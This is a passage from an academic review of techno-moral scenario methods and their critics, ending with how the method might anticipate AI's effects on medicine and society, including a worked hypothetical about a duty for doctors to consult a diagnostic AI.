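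The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Ethical foresight in action* (2024) describes a trial of two scenario formats with 12 people at a conference in Dubai. Half discussed a short factual scenario, and half discussed the same information as a detailed timeline with quotations from people affected by the events. The second group explored more points of view and suggested a wider range of policies, but struggled to digest the longer text in 90 minutes, and one participant felt that it left little more to say. The results are promising but only tentative, because the trial was small and the tool's developers ran the sessions. That participant's complaint supports Arnaldi's idea of letting participants write the story, although they may find this hard. Lehoux, Miller and Williams-Jones (2020), in *Anticipatory governance and moral imagination*, concluded from a public deliberation study that scenarios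 can stimulate moral imagination, but that future interactions between technical and moral issues are difficult to envision.

### Nordmann's case against anticipating the future

In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, the philosopher Nordmann rejects attempts to anticipate a morally different future, explicitly including techno-moral scenarios. He accepts that firefighters should train for an aeroplane crashing into a nuclear power plant and that coastal towns should plan for rising seas. But these events belong to the world as people know it, extended a little in time, which Nordmann calls the future in a trivial sense. A non-trivial future is a different world, whose inhabitants have changed along with their technologies.

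Nordmann thinks anticipating a non-trivial future is incoherent, because it requires knowledge that nobody can have. To work out what mind-reading machines would do to privacy, for example, someone would have to know how society had developed by the time the machines existed. He also finds it paternalistic to judge the technologies of future people by present values. He argues that calling a scenario a possible future makes people less free, because they start preparing for it instead of asking whether they want it. In a related paper he calls the difficulty "plausibility squared", because the writer has to judge what is plausible within a world that is itself only more or less plausible. The repeated rounds of the 2010 procedure are especially open to this objection.

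Nordmann would keep the stories but stop treating them as futures. He thinks readers should visit an imagined world as tourists do, consider its merits and perhaps bring some of it home. Swierstra and colleagues make a very similar comparison between moral imagination and travel, and they could accept much of Nordmann's view, since they also deny that they can predict anything. Arnaldi comes partway towards Nordmann's position by describing scenarios as alternative, internally consistent worlds, not forecasts.

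The remaining disagreement is about whether a scenario should include the route from the present to the future it describes. Unlike a utopia, the method needs this route, because it is meant to show how a technology and a morality change each other step by step. Nordmann is right that nobody can know such a route, but his two kinds of future leave out many ordinary cases. Slimming drugs arrived in a society that already had doctors, insurers and a long-running argument about willpower, and a writer could reasonably have used these to think about what might follow. His objection is much stronger against scenarios about distant technologies that depend on several scientific breakthroughs.

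The charge of paternalism is weaker, because people who design and regulate a technology today affect later generations whether or not they think about those generations. David Guston, a supporter of anticipation whom Nordmann cites, warns that an "ethical ostrich" who ignores the future may help to perpetuate present injustices.

### Checking the promoters' promises

Nordmann had earlier argued, in a criticism he developed with Arie Rip, that ethicists often suppose a spectacular technology might exist and then discuss its consequences as if it certainly would. In doing so, they lend credibility to promises that researchers and companies make to attract money, and neglect more urgent problems. Nordmann and Rip asked ethicists to carry out "reality checks" first. A techno-moral scenario is open to this criticism because its second step starts from promises.

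Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink (2011), in *Assessing Expectations*, accept the criticism but think checking technical possibility is not enough. They divide a promise into claims that the technology will work, that people will use it as intended, and that it is desirable. Their example is a "fertility chip" that men could use to test their sperm at home. It counts sperm cells by measuring the change in electrical resistance as each one passes under a set of electrodes.

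Lucivero and colleagues recommend checking whether the chip is feasible by asking who made the promise, to whom and why, and then visiting the laboratory, where researchers speak more openly about problems. The chip's developers, for instance, did not consider it accurate enough to replace the decisive laboratory tests or to give a result from a single measurement. To check usability, the ethicist works out the "fictive script", the developers' unstated assumptions about how people will behave, such as how men would get the chip and how often they would have to repeat the test. Gynaecologists, patients and others who know the practice can then say whether these assumptions are realistic.

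Checking desirability involves looking for disagreement behind words that everyone approves of, such as privacy and autonomy. Engineers may care most about accuracy, doctors about keeping control of the result, and patients about being able to carry the device. Some patients might claim the freedom not to see a gynaecologist. Lucivero and colleagues conclude that promises tend to be too speculative about what technology will do and too conservative about morality, since they rest on the assumption that people will keep wanting the same things for the same reasons.

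These checks answer much of Nordmann and Rip's criticism for devices already in a laboratory. The obesity pill would fail the first check, because the 2009 chapter never explains how it works. The checks help less with the moral part of a scenario. Lucivero and colleagues define a plausible claim as one that a particular audience finds convincing, and they want to improve the audience's judgement by adding points of view and history. That should remove some bad guesses. But as the previous section's example of sexual morality suggests, an audience in 1950 would probably have found the actual future implausible.

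### Is a likely controversy an important one?

Brey thinks the method has clear advantages over ethical technology assessment because it takes moral change into account, looks further ahead and follows whole chains of argument. He objects that it describes which moral issues are likely to arise and how people are likely to settle them, whereas an ethical analysis should identify the issues that matter. These issues can differ. A technology may be so complex or opaque that the public never notices a serious problem with it. People may also argue fiercely because they misunderstand the technology, or over concerns too parochial for a serious ethical analysis to include.

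The usual reply to Brey's objection is that the method is deliberately descriptive and leaves judgement to the scenario's readers. Arnaldi's 2018 revision is also descriptive, so it is not meant to answer the objection.

The reply works only if readers have the material they need to judge. NEST-ethics helps, because a scenario builder who goes through the whole list may find objections that the public would have missed. But closure selects the resolution that would plausibly win, so a sound argument with few supporters can disappear from the rest of the story. Writing several closures reduces this problem, as would recording the losing objections and asking readers whether they should have lost. Neither step would reveal a problem hidden in the technology itself. Finding one requires the kind of technical and ethical analysis that Brey has in mind.

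### People who do not know what to think

The most recent criticism concerns the theory behind the method. Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022), in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, argue that disturbed routines do not explain why some technologies cause turmoil. People can change their routines easily, for example when they move to another city. A technology that nobody has used yet, such as a chip for selecting the characteristics of one's children, can also unsettle people deeply. And new routines can develop alongside old ones without replacing them.

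Nickel and colleagues argue that moral uncertainty and the collective inquiry it sets off are missing. In 1957, anaesthetists asked Pope Pius XII what to do with comatose patients whom a ventilator could keep breathing. He left the definition of death to the doctors, and two American newspapers drew opposite conclusions from his answer. Home pregnancy tests, which appeared in the late 1970s, raised different questions for different people, which Nickel and colleagues call "differential disruption". Women could find out in private and decide what to do before telling anyone, but some travelled to another town to buy a test because they feared gossip. Medical professionals worried about whether women could use the tests correctly, and about their own authority.

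The criticism fits the obesity story well. The pill's promoters, the defenders of willpower and the supporters of environmental policies all start with settled views and argue as if in a formal debate. NEST-ethics encourages this because it is a list of positions. The underlying theory leaves more room for doubt than the story does, since Dewey's account of ethics begins with people who can no longer rely on habit to decide what to do.

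Arnaldi's invented character, Frans, offers a partial remedy, though Arnaldi did not design him for this purpose. Frans is unsure whether to have the implant, and his reasons conflict. A scenario builder could also ask at the second step who would be uncertain, about what, and who could help them decide. The three historical cases offer limited guidance on timing because the record of uncertainty in each begins well after the technology was introduced, in some cases several years after. Nickel and colleagues leave open how best to anticipate this kind of disruption.

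## Using the method to anticipate the effects of AI

Full techno-moral scenarios about AI are hard to find. Researchers who write about AI cite Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink, but they tend to borrow the idea that technology changes morality and leave out the story. Others write stories about AI for different purposes, in which people's moral views usually stay the same.

### The nearest examples

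Floridi and Strait (2020), in *Ethical Foresight Analysis*, sketch how the method might work for self-driving cars. The cars change how planners design cities, which affects how people judge those who still drive petrol cars. Insurers and legislators then revise the rules on who is liable for an accident, and eventually people think differently about responsibility for negligence and death. The sketch moves neatly from the micro level to the macro level, but it is only one sentence long and includes no objections to these changes.

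In *Moral Imagination for Engineering Teams*, Keeling, Lange and colleagues (2024) describe an exercise for Google's product and engineering teams. They call it a "technomoral scenario" and cite the 2009 chapter. A facilitator reads out a story set in 2034, in which a Dublin company uses a huge machine-learning model to steer rain clouds towards a country called Dryland. Six weeks after the launch, heavy rain has swept away Dryland's topsoil, and farmers in neighbouring Beeland report a large decline in honeybees. Participants play farmers, activists, journalists, engineers and a United Nations spokesperson at a mock public hearing, and then discuss what each of them ought to do.

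The exercise gives engineers practice in seeing a product from other people's positions. But in the story, the farmers of 2034 protest about damaged harvests and Beeland's president protests about the lack of consent, much as they would today. These consequences are morally relevant, but they don't include a change in morality itself. The story also stops before anyone settles the dispute. In a second round, the engineers could ask whether people would start to blame someone for every drought once droughts could be prevented.

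Outside AI, researchers have gone further. The 2011 project report *Assessing the Sociocultural Impacts of Emerging Molecular Technologies for the Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* describes scenarios that draw on history and the reactions of different stakeholders, and that cover morality as well as technology and society.

### Agentic AI and the patient-physician relationship

It is more common, especially in medicine, to use the idea of techno-moral change without writing a scenario. De Boer and Kudina (2021), in *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses*, argue that machine learning is not a neutral aid to diagnosis, because technologies reshape medical concepts and how doctors apply them. *Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care* (2025) lists techno-moral change among the ethical challenges facing a cancer project,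 calls it "notoriously hard to research or predict", and suggests interviewing stakeholders about what they expect. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, reviews the literature on the ethics of drone swarms in disaster response. He warns that if being visible to the swarm comes to mean being eligible for rescue, responders will overlook needs that are hard to measure. A techno-moral scenario could start from this warning, but Longo does not develop it into one.

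In *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ranisch and Salloch (2026) discuss the idea in much more detail. By agentic AI they mean networks of AI agents that pursue complex goals in many steps. In a hypothetical case they cite, a woman with pelvic pain deals with a network in which one agent handles her symptoms, others cover radiology, pathology and surgery, and others arrange appointments and advise on insurance. In February 2026 they found only a few examples of such networks being tested in health care, so most of what they discuss had not yet happened.

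Ranisch and Salloch take the distinction between morally relevant and moral consequences from the 2009 chapter. Biased or invented answers belong to the former, and they mostly set these aside to ask how agentic AI could change medical morality itself. They organise their answer with a taxonomy from Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, who identify six mechanisms in three domains:

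| Domain | Mechanisms | A change that Ranisch and Salloch anticipate |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | New options; different costs of deciding | Doctors acquire a duty to use AI that outperforms them |
| Relation | New relationships; different burdens and expectations; shifts in power | Patients expect doctors to explain and vouch for what the AI recommends |
| Perception | New information, mental models and metaphors | People come to see empathy as a technical performance and not a human capacity |

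The duty to use AI follows the reasoning of "ought implies can". Ranisch and Salloch quote the chapter's remark that new abilities can "kiss to life dormant obligations", and note that some researchers already foresee a professional obligation to use AI. If agentic systems become better at diagnosis, people may regard a doctor who ignores them as negligent. The change in patients' expectations is less obvious. AI agents tend to sound confident and agreeable, so patients who are used to them may think less of a doctor who admits uncertainty.

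A writer can use NEST-ethics to anticipate what people might say about a technology, and Danaher and Sætra's taxonomy to anticipate how the technology might change what they think. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025), a friendly reply, points out that the taxonomy omits the role of concepts. The duty to use AI, for example, depends on people stretching the concept of negligence to cover a careful doctor who relied on her own judgement.

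To judge such changes, Ranisch and Salloch suggest starting from the purpose of medicine, which is to promote, restore and preserve health, and accepting new arrangements that serve it equally well or better. This standard is more definite than the "core values" of the 2009 chapter. But they expect agentic AI to encourage a view of health as something to monitor and optimise constantly, which would change the standard along with the practices it is supposed to judge.

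They leave out the staged controversy and its closure. Nobody in their article argues for or against the duty to use AI, and nothing settles the matter. They put the anticipated changes under separate headings, which makes it hard to see how one might affect another. They discuss the new duty in one place and doctors' loss of skill in the next, citing a 2025 study of endoscopists who had worked with AI. They observe only later that society could become either less or more tolerant of medical error, although all three changes could affect the same doctor.

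### An illustration: the duty to consult an AI

In a hypothetical hospital, doctors are responsible for their own diagnoses. Few people blame a doctor for missing a tumour that most competent doctors would have missed. The hospital then buys a network of AI agents that reads records, orders tests and proposes diagnoses. In the hospital's own trial, the network misses fewer cancers than the doctors do. Its promoters say that it will save lives, that patients are entitled to the best diagnosis available, and that doctors have always adopted better instruments.

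The conflict begins when a doctor who did not consult the network misses a tumour, and the patient's family calls this negligence. The doctors' association replies that the trial covered only common cancers. It adds that a duty to consult the network would soon become a duty to obey it, because few doctors would risk overruling it. Trainees worry that they will never learn to diagnose unaided, and that nobody will notice the network's mistakes. Some patients demand access to the network as a right, while others want a doctor who can explain the diagnosis. The promoters answer that trainees can practise on old cases, and that doctors already rely on scanners they can't build or repair.

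The dispute could close in several ways:

- **The technology changes.** The hospital sets up the network to give its opinion only after the doctor has written down her own.
- **The morality changes.** The profession comes to regard it as a fault to trust one's own judgement over a better system.
- **Both change.** The network has to show its evidence, doctors have to consult it but may reject its advice if they record why, and the hospital answers for the network's errors.

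The mixed ending is plausible because it keeps a robust principle, that doctors should act for the patient's good, and changes only the rules for applying it. Suppose the hospital adopts this arrangement. Ten years later, few of its doctors have ever diagnosed a difficult case alone, and hardly any reject the network's advice. The arrangement relied on doctors being able to judge that advice, which they now find very hard. The principle that "ought implies can" helped to create the duty to consult the network, but now it weakens the duty to think independently. The next dispute is about how much assurance a doctor's signature on a diagnosis provides.

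Ranisch and Salloch mention most of these elements. The story connects them, since the first settlement causes the loss of skill that later undermines it. It also suggests that tolerance of error could fall for doctors who work alone while rising for those who follow the network. And it gives the hospital a reason to prefer the design in which doctors write down their own diagnosis first, because this would keep them in practice. None of this makes the story likely. It assumes from the start that the network outperforms the doctors, which is the kind of assumption Nordmann criticises, and another writer could have let the doctors' association win.

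### What computing researchers use scenarios for

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, reviewed a decade of papers in the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, up to January 2025. They screened 555 records and kept 59 papers that used scenarios to explore the future of an emerging technology. Of these, 21 (36%) were mainly about AI, and all but one of the 21 appeared in 2022 or later. Barnett and colleagues sorted the 59 papers by their main objective:

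| Main objective | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gather stakeholders' needs and values | 22 | 37% |
| Empower marginalised groups to imagine technological futures | 12 | 20% |
| Provoke ethical reflection and critical awareness | 10 | 17% |
| Anticipate threats and risks | 10 | 17% |
| Explore perceptions and impact of novel technologies | 5 | 8% |

The review has no category for moral change, so it doesn't show what share of papers deal with it. The closest category is ethical reflection, which contains ten papers, only two of them about AI. One used the television series *Black Mirror* to teach computing students about ethics. The other asked developers to fill in model cards, documents that report how a machine-learning model performs. The developers thought about the ethics of their decisions, but wrote down only the decisions they considered ethical. Barnett and colleagues' definition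 of ethical reflection includes questioning norms, so some of the ten papers may touch on moral change. But a paper could fit the definition without imagining a future in which people's norms are different.

These figures cover only computing research. The review left out philosophy and ethics journals, where techno-moral scenarios are more likely to appear, and its search terms did not include the method's name. But in 64% of the papers it covered, people without professional expertise helped to write or evaluate the scenarios, as Arnaldi recommends.

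Work in other fields shows how the choice of method affects what a scenario can reveal. Wieczorek, in *Using ethical scenarios to explore the future of artificial intelligence*, imagines four futures in which schools use AI to deliver lessons, to manage students, for both or for neither. The scenarios contain value conflicts and moral dilemmas, but they differ in how schools use AI, not in what people believe is right. Wildt and Schweizer focus on changing values. They explore cross-impact balances, a technique in which researchers rate how strongly each development encourages or hinders the others and then look for combinations that fit together. This makes assumptions easier to inspect than they are in a story, though someone still has to supply the ratings.

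### Testing reactions by experiment

A written scenario cannot show whether people would react as its writer imagines. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose testing this by experiment. Researchers would simulate a future technology, randomly assign participants to different versions of it, and measure what they think and do. The simulation might be a written description, a mock-up of an app or a virtual-reality scene. In some studies, participants have talked to a robot boss without knowing that a person was controlling it.

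Rahwan and colleagues' main example is their own research on self-driving cars. As citizens, participants wanted the cars to save as many lives as possible in an unavoidable accident, but as consumers they preferred cars that put passengers first. A scenario writer could easily have missed this, because the same people hold both views. Rahwan and colleagues note that by 2024 Waymo was running a fully autonomous taxi service in San Francisco, so researchers can start to compare people's answers about imaginary cars with how they treat real ones.

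An experiment could also test part of the hospital story. Researchers could describe the same missed tumour to several groups and vary whether the doctor had followed the AI, overruled it, ignored it or had no access to it. If participants blamed the doctor who ignored the AI no more than the doctor who had no access to it, the story's dispute over negligence would look less plausible. Bachmakova and colleagues used much the same design to study Ozempic, a drug that already exists.

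Rahwan and colleagues identify three threats to the validity of such experiments. Participants may be bad at predicting their own reactions, researchers may get the technology wrong, and society may change before the technology arrives. The COVID-19 pandemic, for instance, made people more willing to accept care robots. Rahwan and colleagues therefore recommend studying technologies that already exist as small prototypes, with moderate effects that appear soon. For AI, this means narrow applications such as medical triage. They think researchers could test whether people accept parents choosing an embryo's traits, but studying how such choices affect the stigma around those traits over the years would be much harder.

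Techno-moral scenarios are mainly about slow changes of that sort, but participants in experiments bring today's morality with them. Experiments are therefore better for checking how a controversy opens than how it reaches closure. A scenario writer could still use them to discard implausible first moves before adding two or three further rounds.

### How far ahead to look

Seth Lazar's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), responds to critics who distrust all speculation about AI. Some of their objections are moral and resemble Nordmann and Rip's concern that speculation feeds hype and neglects present harms. Critics also doubt that forecasts are reliable, because forecasters often infer a technology's effects from its design and forget the society that will use it. Lazar agrees that this happens. Some writers expected the internet to trap people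 in echo chambers, and others expected AI-generated content alone to destroy democratic institutions, but events were more complicated.

Lazar's remedy is to ask what hazards and opportunities would follow if AI systems gained a certain capability, given the institutions that exist now. He would normally stay within a "technological horizon", meaning the possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from what they know about AI and present society. He cites researchers who showed early on that careless use of machine learning would discriminate against minorities, and he credits them with reducing the harm. Nobody can observe what would have happened without their warnings, but the example is a fair reply to the charge that looking ahead only feeds hype.

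Lazar wants to hold social structures relatively fixed, because uncertainty grows enormously when both the technology and its surroundings can vary. This is awkward for techno-moral scenarios, which have to let at least morality vary. *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society* (2024) goes further and uses the history of atomic technology to argue that scenarios of AI need matching scenarios of society, because a technology's effects depend heavily on when and where it emerges. Swierstra and Keulartz's obesity scenarios made a similar point about politics. A workable compromise is to let one norm change at a time and hold the rest of society fixed, at least in the first round.

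Lazar is less strict about transformative AI, meaning AI that rapidly changes nearly every sector of society and has capabilities that are hard to foresee. He suspects that it lies within the horizon, because it will probably resemble existing systems, come from the companies that now lead the field, and arrive in a world that is still recognisable. He argues that if it would affect everything, holding the rest of society constant becomes the riskier assumption. He also thinks that tracing how society might get there is more justified than simply picturing the result. This supports the step-by-step procedure of 2010, though Lazar admits that such anticipation remains risky.

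In April 2025 Lazar thought AI agents might remain impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in use for years. That now looks unlikely, because as of late 2026 agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Such rapid progress strengthens the case for anticipating AI's effects, but it also means that a scenario can go out of date before its writer has finished interviewing stakeholders.

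AI may also raise questions for which past controversies are a poor guide. Floridi and Strait warn that a writer who relies on such controversies can miss new concerns, especially when a technology has few precedents, and this applies to NEST-ethics too. Lazar observes that existing moral and political theories assume that people are roughly equal in ability and vulnerable to one another. An AI agent that qualified as a moral person might be able to copy itself, merge with another agent or split in two. A dispute over whether each copy should have a vote would have no close parallel in debates about nuclear power or genetically modified crops.
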